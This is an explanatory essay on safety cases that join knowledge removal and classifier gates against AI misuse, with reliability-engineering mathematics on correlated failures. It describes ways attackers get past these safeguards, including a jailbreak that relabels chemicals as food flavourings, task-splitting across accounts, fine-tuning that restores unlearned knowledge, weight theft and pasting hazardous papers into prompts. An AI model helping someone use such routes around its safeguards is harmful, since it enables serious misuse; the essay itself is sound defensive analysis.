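# Combining knowledge removal and classifier gates in arguments that an AI model is safe from misuse

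## The two safeguards and the argument that joins them

Large language models learn from such a broad body of text that they pick up dangerous knowledge. A model that can help a student with virology may also be able to help someone make a virus deadlier. Misuse here means deliberately using a model's help to cause serious harm, and developers worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models might help someone build a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025).

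Developers can limit misuse by trying to leave the model without hazardous knowledge (knowledge removal) or by putting a checkpoint between the model and its users (a classifier gate). Using several safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses, is called defence in depth. Safety engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The picture suggests that a stack of slices is safer than any single slice, but it doesn't show how much safer, which a developer needs to know to argue that risk is low.

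### What each safeguard changes

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text before training starts, so that the model never learns from it. This is difficult because a modern training set holds hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore used a quick check followed by a more careful one. A program first looks for words typical of papers on biological threats. More than nine documents in ten contain too few of these words to matter and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small language model that the researchers trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. In their strictest setting, they skipped this second check and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the total. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed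 single words and word fragments from otherwise harmless documents, because models pick up knowledge even from scraps of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages.

Nobody can switch filtering off. To reverse it, someone has to train the model on what the filter removed, which requires the ability to train the model and a supply of good hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text would be harder to get. A better filter helps only the developer's next model, unless the developer pays for a new training run. Filtered models can also still use information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer, their filtered models used it.

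To make a finished model unlearn something, the developer collects examples of what it should forget, usually with a second set of what it should keep. The developer then trains or edits the model until it does badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another method pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction while holding its other representations steady. Ideally, the model retains none of the target knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe this goal in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, but argue that unlearning cannot be a complete solution for controlling what a model can do, partly because a model may rebuild a deleted chemical synthesis from the ordinary chemistry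 it kept.

Unlearning is also much easier to undo than filtering. Anyone who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on examples they choose, can often bring the knowledge back; Bengio and colleagues cite studies that needed fewer than 100 examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the verb "suppress" for what unlearning does to dangerous capabilities, which is probably a safer word than "remove". Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also contrast fragile unlearning with more durable filtering, though their own method combines elements of both. They filter the training text and then, at intervals during training, push the model away from some of the documents they removed. With any of these methods, a developer should expect partial removal, in which some usable hazardous knowledge remains or is easy to restore.

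A classifier gate is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the traffic and estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The system blocks anything above a set threshold, and the model's knowledge stays unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's gate developed. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it with tricks such as having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The newer exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. To save computation, a lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second check that needs more computation. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple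 formula applied to the model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes to produce text.

The operator of a gate can tighten it, retrain it after a new attack or turn it off. Users can't change the gate, but they can look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust. A stricter threshold would stop more attackers but also turn away more legitimate virologists.

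Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, divide safeguards in the same way. "Shaping" a model's capabilities means ensuring that the model lacks the harmful knowledge, through data filtering or unlearning. "Gating" them means keeping users away from knowledge that the model has. Gating includes classifiers, rules about who gets access, and refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, though it is easy to mistake for knowledge removal because both alter the model itself.

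### Three kinds of access

How well either safeguard holds depends on what the attacker can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access, from fully closed models to fully open ones. Three kinds of access matter for these two safeguards.

Most people use the model through a monitored service, either in an app or by sending requests from their own software. The model runs on the developer's machines, and every exchange goes through the classifier gate. Users cannot alter the model, so both safeguards are in place, but they do control what they send. A user can split a dangerous task into steps that look harmless, spread the steps over several accounts, or paste in a scientific paper that supplies knowledge the model was never taught.

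Some customers can also fine-tune the model. They upload examples, and the developer trains a version of the model on them and runs it for the customer. The gate can stay in place because the model never leaves the developer's machines, but the customer can now influence what the model knows. This can weaken unlearning in particular, even if the customer means no harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid a related safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, but did not increase their filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A developer might screen the uploaded examples, but this would be a third safeguard that can fail in its own ways.

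The last kind of attacker holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Some developers publish the weights and cannot recall them afterwards. An attacker could also steal the weights of a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. An attacker with the weights can run the model on their own hardware without the gate. Knowledge removal is then the only safeguard left, and it has to withstand as much fine-tuning as the attacker can carry out.

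### "It cannot help" and "they cannot get it to help"

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it now features in the safety policies of leading AI developers. The writer begins with one broad claim, for instance that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the smaller claims include that the harmful requests used in testing resemble what real attackers would ask, and that the red team, the people hired to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do, is more skilled than the novices the developer worries about. This structure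 lets a sceptic identify the exact claim that looks weak.

Knowledge removal suits an inability argument: the model is safe because it cannot give the help an attacker needs. A gate suits a gating argument, in which the model could give that help but users cannot get it to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contains sample wording for both. In the inability wording, the developer claims that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. In the gating wording, the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm and must promise that the restrictions work, that nobody will modify the system to get around them, and that nobody will steal the weights.

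The inability argument is the stronger of the two if it is true, because it would hold for all three kinds of access and against any new jailbreak. It is also easier to refute, since a single convincing demonstration of dangerous help may be enough. Clymer and colleagues cannot make this argument because they assume that their imaginary assistant, stripped of its safeguards, would provide real uplift (an increase in a person's chance of causing harm due to the model's help).

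A model that has lost only some of its harmful knowledge fits neither argument well. It still gives useful answers to some harmful requests, so the developer cannot truthfully claim that it is unable to help. But it gives fewer such answers than before, and the developer will want some credit for that reduction.

### The joined argument

The natural way to get that credit is to count both safeguards in one claim. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, comes close to doing so in general terms. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends several imperfect layers with "uncorrelated failure modes", chosen so that if they fail, "they fail independently of each other". O'Brien and colleagues start from knowledge removal and arrive at the pairing. They reason that classifiers on a closed model will probably never stop every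 attack, so filtering may be worth having there too.

Written out in full, with invented figures, the argument runs like this:

1. An attacker who wants this model's help has to go through the monitored service.
2. The developer's test set of harmful requests is a fair sample of what attackers would ask.
3. Knowledge removal fails on 20% of those requests, meaning that the model can still give useful help with them.
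4. The gate fails on 5% of them, meaning that it lets both the request and the answer through.
5. The attacker gets help only if both safeguards fail on the same request.
6. The two safeguards fail independently of each other.
7. So the attacker gets help on 20% of 5% of requests, which is 1%.
8. At 1%, the risk is below the level that the developer has promised to stay under.

Engineers call each occasion on which a safeguard is needed a demand. Here a demand is one harmful request, premise 5 describes a joint failure, and the 1% is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attacker gets useful help. Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests. The gate alone would let 50 through. With removal as well, the model can help with only 200 of the 1,000, and the gate stops 95% of those, so 10 get through. Adding removal therefore seems to make the system five times safer,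 even though removal fails on 20% of requests.

In the test behind premise 4, the gate passed 5% of all the harmful requests. The calculation is correct only if the gate also passes 5% of the 200 requests that the model can still answer, and those requests may be unusual. Step 8 is a separate unsupported inference, because an attacker can try again after a refusal, and some plans may need one good answer and others fifty.

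Three questions decide how much of the 1% survives.

The two safeguards may not fail independently. Hazardous knowledge may slip past a filter because it looks like ordinary biology, and requests for it may look ordinary to the gate as well. A single fact that makes both safeguards fail is called a common cause. The two failure rates are not enough to determine whether a common cause exists, since rates of 20% and 5% are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 5%.

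The evidence for the two safeguards may not be independent, even if the safeguards have nothing in common. The developer may have measured both rates with the same list of requests and the same automatic grader. If the list leaves out what a serious attacker would ask, both measured rates could be too low, and multiplying them compounds the error.

Premise 1 limits the argument to users of the monitored service, so the calculation does not cover every route to harm. A customer who fine-tunes the model may raise the 20% before sending any harmful requests. For a thief who has the weights, the gate always fails, so the product is 20% of 100%, or 20%, and it rises once the thief starts fine-tuning.

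## When two failure rates may be multiplied

The joined argument's 1% failure rate is the product of 20% and 5%, which is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. If they do not, calculating the joint failure rate also requires knowing how often one safeguard fails when the other does, which the joined argument does not include.

For each harmful request, let X be 1 if knowledge removal fails and 0 if it holds, and define Y the same way for the gate. The average of X is removal's failure rate, p₁, and the average of Y is the gate's, p₂. The product XY is 1 only when both safeguards fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus p₁p₂. The joint failure rate therefore equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance for any two safeguards.

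A covariance is hard to interpret because its size depends on how common the failures are. Dividing it by the standard deviations of X and Y, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), turns it into the failure correlation, φ. Written with φ, the sum becomes:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For rates of 20% and 5% the square root is about 0.087, so every 0.1 of correlation adds nearly one percentage point. The number of requests that get past both safeguards depends heavily on φ:

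| φ | Requests that get through, per 1,000 | Gate's failure rate on requests the model can answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 36 | 18% |
| 0.46 | 50 | 25% |

With these two rates, φ cannot rise above about 0.46, because the safeguards cannot fail together more often than the gate fails. In general, the joint failure rate is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. These bounds hold however the failures depend on each other. A developer who knows only the two rates therefore cannot claim a joint failure rate below 5%, which is the failure rate of the gate alone.

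Small correlations matter more when failures are rare. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. If the correlation between their failures is φ = 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, which tries to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program. The teams work from one specification without talking to each other, and the versions run side by side, with a majority vote deciding the output. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical work because N versions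 cost about N times as much as one. People have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted 28th program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at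 these rates.

Some pairs were much worse than that. Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 20 failed 936 times, so by chance they would have had about two failures in common. They had 325, although φ for the pair is only about 0.22. Version 7 failed 71 tests, and version 12, from the other university, failed all of them too, so using version 12 as a backup would have caught none of version 7's failures.

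The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Some programmers checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Even the student with the most professional experience of this kind of work made mistakes that others made.

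Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and did not conclude that writing several versions was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs from the same experiment, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer writing a safety case has one particular pair of safeguards, and a good average over many pairs is weak evidence about that pair.

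### Demands that are hard for everyone

It is tempting to blame these results on teams that were not really independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that perfectly independent teams would have the same trouble. They imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

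joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least the product of the two separate rates. It equals the product only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which no program ever fails on 99% of demands, while on the remaining 1%, between 10% and 70% of programs fail, depending on the demand. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands overall. Squaring that rate gives about 0.003% as the share of demands on which two programs both fail, but the actual share is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher. If one program fails, the demand was almost certainly a hard one, and a second program has a 64% chance of failing too.

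Removal and a gate are not two attempts at the same program. They work in different ways, and different demands may be hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the variance becomes a covariance:

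joint failure rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 harmful requests use the vocabulary of ordinary biology. Removal fails on 60% of them because the data filter let similar documents through, and the gate fails on 21% because the requests look innocent. On the other 800, removal fails on 10% and the gate on 1%. Overall, removal fails on 20% of requests and the gate on 5%. Multiplying these overall rates gives 10 requests that get past both safeguards, but the expected number is 26, even if the safeguards fail independently within each group.

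Now suppose the 200 requests are about notorious weapons. So many texts discuss these weapons that removal again fails on 60%, but the gate recognises the requests easily and misses only 1%. The other 800 are about obscure hazards. The model learned little about them, so removal fails on 10%, while the gate classifies requests about them with less confidence and misses 6%. The overall rates are still 20% and 5%, but only six requests get through.

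Two overall failure rates don't show which situation applies. Breaking the results down by type of request helps, even if the breakdown is available for only one safeguard. *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) considers a nuclear reactor with two shutdown channels. Engineers knew how often the hardware in one channel would fail on each type of demand, but had only an average for the software in the other. The paper shows that the worst case occurs when the software's failures fall on the types of demand where the hardware is weakest. Similarly, a developer may know that, out of 1,000 requests, removal fails on 60% of those in one group of 200 and on 10% of the rest. If the gate fails on 50 requests, the worst case is that all 50 are in that group, and 60% of them, or 30 requests, get through both safeguards.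 This gives a bound of 3%, which is higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates but lower than the 5% for the gate alone.

The 3% figure still depends on requests within each group being alike, so that the safeguards fail independently there. Bishop and colleagues attach the same condition to their own bound. They also point out that multiplication is safe if one channel is equally likely to fail on every demand, because the two channels then fail independently no matter how much the other's failure rate varies. A gate that missed 5% of every type of request would qualify, but a gate that depends on recognising harmful wording seems unlikely to miss every type equally often.

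Testing the two safeguards together avoids the need for φ, because the tester can count joint failures directly. This is not always possible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aviation demands. But joint failures that occur about 1% of the time are common enough to count, at least for the kinds of request that the testers think of sending.

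### A safeguard that may never fail

Multiplying failure rates is better justified if one of the safeguards might never fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this idea from a real case, the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was flawless, so the target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down. An engineer might reasonably claim that the backup has no design faults, while admitting some chance of being wrong.

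Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in the way that matters, however long it is used. They write pA for the failure rate of the complicated channel, A, and pB for the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. They interpret pB as the share of systems containing a fault among all those that the same development process might have produced.

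The proof is short:

1. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which makes four combinations.
2. The system is safe if A works, and it is safe if B is perfect. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about that combination, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's failure rate is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
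4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. Knowing it gives no clue to whether A will fail on the demand that has just arrived, so the two probabilities are independent.
5. The system's failure rate is therefore at most pA × pB.

Step 4 fails for an ordinary pair of safeguards. If pB were the rate at which B fails, a failure of A would be a sign that the demand was hard, which would make B more likely to fail as well. But pB is the probability that B has a flaw at all, and a hard demand does not make that more likely. The drawback is the harsh assumption in step 3, which gives an imperfect B no credit even if it would have caught nearly everything.

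### The common-cause term

In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and news about one can change an assessor's opinion of the other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may start to wonder whether the engineers understood what the system was for, and B's engineers worked from the same understanding. (How doubts about evidence combine is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.) Littlewood and Rushby collect every worry of this sort in a single probability, C, that some common cause defeats both channels. They assume that if such a cause exists the system fails on every demand. With PA and PB as the assessor's probabilities when there is no common cause, the bound becomes:

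system failure rate ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

They suggest plausible values for a well-built safety system: 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Improving the channels could at most halve the total, because C would remain. If PA and PB both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

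An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 showed that a common cause can defeat safeguards even in a carefully engineered system. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board, and the crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the system was designed to use the healthier one. Both had known faults, and the one the system judged healthier could not send commands. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The main system and its monitor both failed because the designers had wrongly defined what counted as a healthy computer.

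Regulators deal with such possibilities by setting claim limits, which are the lowest failure probabilities they will let a developer claim, however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly stop at about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system. For common-cause faults in civil nuclear plants, the recommended limit is 1 in 100,000. A claim limit stops developers from reducing their estimate of C until the product appears to be the whole risk. These numbers come from industries with decades of operating experience. Language models have no comparable record, so a developer would struggle to defend figures close to these.

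### Nearly perfect

Perfection is also hard to test for. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) points out that after a long run of successes, the system may be perfect, or its failure rate may be too low for a failure to have occurred yet. If an assessor starts with only a few limited beliefs about the system, then in the worst case even an infinite run of successes does not raise the probability that it is perfect.

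Their solution is to ask for slightly less. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure rate is at most some tiny number, ε. If B is quasi-perfect, the system cannot fail more often than ε, because it fails only when B does. If B is not quasi-perfect, they assume as before that it fails whenever A does. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives the new bound, in which pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect:

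system failure rate ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

Setting ε to zero gives the original theorem. How small ε must be depends on how many demands the system will face. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years. To be 99% confident that the system will handle all 100 demands without a failure, ε must be about 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, an AI service that receives 10,000 harmful requests would need an ε of about 1 in a million, and a popular service might receive far more requests.

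### Removal as the possibly perfect safeguard

None of these papers is about language models, so applying the theorem to knowledge removal and a classifier gate is an extrapolation. All the figures used in that extrapolation are invented.

The gate has to be channel A because it can rely only on signs of harm, such as the wording of a request. Littlewood and Rushby discuss a similar difficulty with monitors on aircraft. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but the roll rate was a poor sign of a fault. How well a sign works varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby measure it as a failure rate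 and think perfection is the wrong notion for it.

Removal can be channel B because complete removal would apply to the whole model, so no harmful request would get useful help from it. Suppose the gate fails on 5% of requests, and the developer has good reason to put the chance that removal is incomplete at 10%. The bound is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The developer is justified in multiplying these figures without knowing φ.

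In the joined argument, however, removal failed on 20% of the test requests, and even one failure would have shown that removal was incomplete. So pB is 1, and the bound is 5% × 1, which is the gate's own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby are equally strict about software. If final testing turns up one failure, the engineers can no longer claim that the channel is perfect and must replace all of it.

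The rate at which removal fails is easy to confuse with the probability that removal is incomplete, because the arithmetic can look identical. One developer finds that removal fails on 20% of requests. Another has found no failures but thinks there is a 20% chance that removal is incomplete. Both can multiply by the gate's 5% failure rate to get 1%, but a theorem justifies this only for the second developer. The two figures also imply different risks if an attacker sends 100 different requests. Suppose the first developer's safeguards are independent and each request has a fresh 1% chance of success. The attacker then has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. With the second developer's safeguards, the attacker gets no help if removal is complete. If it is incomplete, at least one of the 100 requests will almost certainly get past the gate, so the overall chance of getting help is about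 20%. Zhao and colleagues note the general rule that a system's chance of never failing, however long it runs, is at least the probability that it is perfect.

Assuming quasi-perfection does not make the argument work for partial removal either. If the developer were 90% sure that removal failed on at most 0.1% of requests, the bound would be about 0.6%, nearly as good as before. But if ε has to be 20% to cover what removal is known to leave behind, the bound is 20%, four times the bound for the gate alone.

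Partial removal may still be useful when the bound is 5%, because the real joint failure rate might be 1% or lower. The theorem cannot show this because its bound does not count any protection from an imperfect channel, so the developer would have to test both safeguards on the same requests.

The developer could also claim complete removal on only some topics. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 requests concern topics on which nobody has extracted any useful help, and the developer puts the chance that removal is incomplete there at 10%. If the gate fails on 5% of requests on every topic, the bound for these 600 is three successful requests. For the other 400, where removal is known to be partial, the bound is 20. The total is 23 requests, or 2.3%, which is less than half the 5% bound from the gate alone. The developer has to choose the topics before looking at the results, because otherwise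 it could claim complete removal for whichever requests removal happened to work on.

Showing that the chance of incomplete removal is even as low as 10% would take a lot of evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have checked with mathematical proofs. A large neural network is not simple, and no one can prove that it lacks a piece of knowledge. The evidence would mostly be failed attempts to extract the knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues found that kind of evidence very weak.

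The term C covers common causes of failure. For example, a developer might well use one list of hazardous topics both to filter the training data and to train the gate. If the list omits a topic, neither safeguard covers it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause, the gate fails on 5% of requests, and there is a 10% chance that removal is incomplete. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 10.45%. If better evidence cut the chance of incomplete removal to 1%, the bound would fall only to about 10.05%. Both bounds exceed the gate's 5% failure rate because that rate assumes there is no common cause.

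Assuming that a common cause defeats both safeguards on every request is pessimistic, because a missing topic might account for only a fifth of what attackers ask. Even so, a 10% chance that both safeguards fail on a fifth of requests adds 2% to the combined failure rate, four times the 0.5% found by multiplying the two rates. This developer would gain more from checking the list for missing topics than from improving either safeguard.

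### When attackers choose the demand

All these models assume that demands arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee state explicitly that each input is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Littlewood and Rushby likewise want test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. This is sensible for a reactor, because pipes burst regardless of which situations the software handles badly, but attackers search for those situations and remember what worked.

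An average over all requests can therefore mislead. In the example with 200 requests in the vocabulary of ordinary biology, 2.6% of all requests got through. An attacker who notices the pattern will send only requests of that kind, and 12.6% of those get through. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak is worse still, because the gate fails nearly every time, so pA is close to 1 and the bound is pB. That bound is 10% if the developer has a good case for complete removal, but it is not useful if removal is known to be partial. The same bound applies to a thief who has the weights.

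Attackers' choices also undermine step 4 of the proof. A fault in a reactor's backup system has no effect on which demands arrive, but attackers can find out whether a model is useful to them. Most will give up or go elsewhere if removal has worked, but if dangerous knowledge remains, they have a reason to keep working on the gate and to share what they learn. The gate may then fail more often when removal has failed.

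A weaker bound still holds despite this problem. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that the gate fails and removal is incomplete equals pB multiplied by the gate's failure rate *given that removal is incomplete*. Suppose the gate misses 5% of requests in a routine test but 40% when skilled people know the model behind it is worth the effort. With a 10% chance of incomplete removal, the bound is 4% instead of 0.5%. The developer could estimate the 40% by giving a red team plenty of time to attack the gate in front of a model that still has its hazardous knowledge, and letting them learn from each refusal. Testing the gate only in front of the cleaned model could make it look stronger than it is, because the attackers might get nothing useful even when they got through.

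### When users bring the missing knowledge

In the theorem, "perfect" means never failing on any demand the system could meet, and for a language model the demand includes whatever the user puts in the prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use hazardous material supplied this way. So if harmful requests may come with documents attached, removal fails on some of them and pB is 1, even if training left no trace of the material in the model. A model that can search the web might also fetch such documents itself.

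Fine-tuning also breaks the claim, because a customer who trains the model on new examples creates a different channel B, and the evidence that the old one was complete does not automatically apply to it. The developer would need to show that removal withstands any training the service allows, or repeat the assessment for each fine-tuned model.

Because users can supply hazardous material in the prompt, a developer could make the smaller claim that the model adds no hazardous knowledge of its own to what the user already has. Knowledge removal might fully achieve that. The safety case would then need a separate argument about how much the model helps someone who has the right paper but cannot understand it, which for some weapons could be most of the help a novice needs. Only the gate can stop these requests. If they make up 300 of every 1,000 requests and the gate misses 5% of them, 15 get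 through, however thoroughly the developer cleaned the training data.

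## Combining two lines of evidence for one safety claim

Two safeguards can fail independently while the evidence about them is wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer in the joined argument used the same automatic grader for both safeguards to decide which answers would help an attacker, and the grader missed half of them. The developer measured failure rates of 20% for removal and 5% for the gate, but the true rates are 40% and 10%. Even with independent failures, 4% of harmful requests succeed, rather than the 1% the developer calculated. Conversely, careful, separate tests might measure both rates correctly even though the safeguards tend to fail on the same requests.

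The failure correlation, φ, is a property of the safeguards, whether or not anyone tests them. Whether two bodies of evidence could be wrong together depends on what the developer assumed while collecting them. Safety engineers study this problem in multi-legged arguments, which support a single claim with separate lines of evidence. A British defence standard, for instance, suggested using mathematical proof as one leg and statistical testing as another.

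### What an argument leg contains

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe an argument leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. Confidence therefore describes the assessor's belief about the system, unlike a failure rate, which describes how the system behaves.

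In their example, the claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and the evidence is 4,603 test demands without a failure. A system that failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all, so the evidence gives 99% confidence in the claim. This assumes that the test demands are representative of real ones and statistically independent of each other.

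An assessor may not be sure of that. Bloomfield and Littlewood take the worst case, in which the claim is false whenever the assumptions are false. If α is the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, then:

doubt in the claim ≤ α × P(assumptions true) + P(assumptions false)

If α is 1% and there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are false, the bound is 1.99%, almost double what it would be if the assumptions were certain. More testing can push α towards zero, but the bound can't fall below the 1% chance that the assumptions are false. Similarly, asking a language model another 10,000 questions does little to show that they were the right kind of questions.

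### What a second leg adds

A second leg can help if it relies on different assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply. Two legs that each give 90% confidence would then give 99% together, because 10% of 10% is 1%. They think real legs will seldom be independent. An assessor who learns that the test demands were unrealistic may wonder what else the engineers misunderstood, including things the other leg depends on.

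They work through a case with two statistical legs. For each leg, α is 10% and there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are false, so either leg alone gives 81% confidence. The gain from using both depends on how likely it is that both sets of assumptions are false:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
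| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% (they are never false together) | 90% |

Confidence does not exceed 90% because the calculation cautiously treats two sound legs as no better than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence in the 1% row would rise to 97.2% when the assumptions are independent, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think that may be too optimistic.

Legs of different kinds can give more confidence. Suppose the second leg is a proof that the software has no faults, which is conclusive if the engineers wrote the specification correctly. If each leg independently has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, confidence reaches 98.1%, compared with 81% from testing alone and 90% from proof alone. One relevant failure refutes the claim of perfection, as in the possibly-perfect theorem, and leaves only the testing leg.

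Engineers can also choose assumptions that are unlikely to be false together. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that each leg would then have to assume less, so it would need more evidence to reach the same confidence. They also warn against expecting too much from diversity. Physicists around the world checked each other's measurements of constants such as the speed of light, yet remained overconfident about their accuracy for more than a century.

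### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study arguments that combine testing and proof. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Theirs includes the system's true failure rate, the correctness of the specification, and the correctness of the test oracle, which decides whether the system responded correctly in each test. The oracle depends on the specification, so doubt about one affects doubt about the other. They made the worst-case assumptions that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that a system always passes verification against a faulty specification. They then solved the network algebraically to see how the final doubt varies with an expert's prior beliefs.

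In one example, either leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. In another, verification alone left 12%, testing alone left 7.4%, and both left 6.2%, so verification added little. The examples differ in several beliefs, one of which is how the two possible mistakes go together. In the less successful example, the expert saw a 20% chance of a faulty specification, a 20% chance of a faulty oracle and a 10% chance of both, when independence would imply 4%. In the more successful one, the chance of both was also 10%, but independence would have implied 17.5%. (Littlewood and Wright's text describes this second link as positive, but their figures make it negative.)

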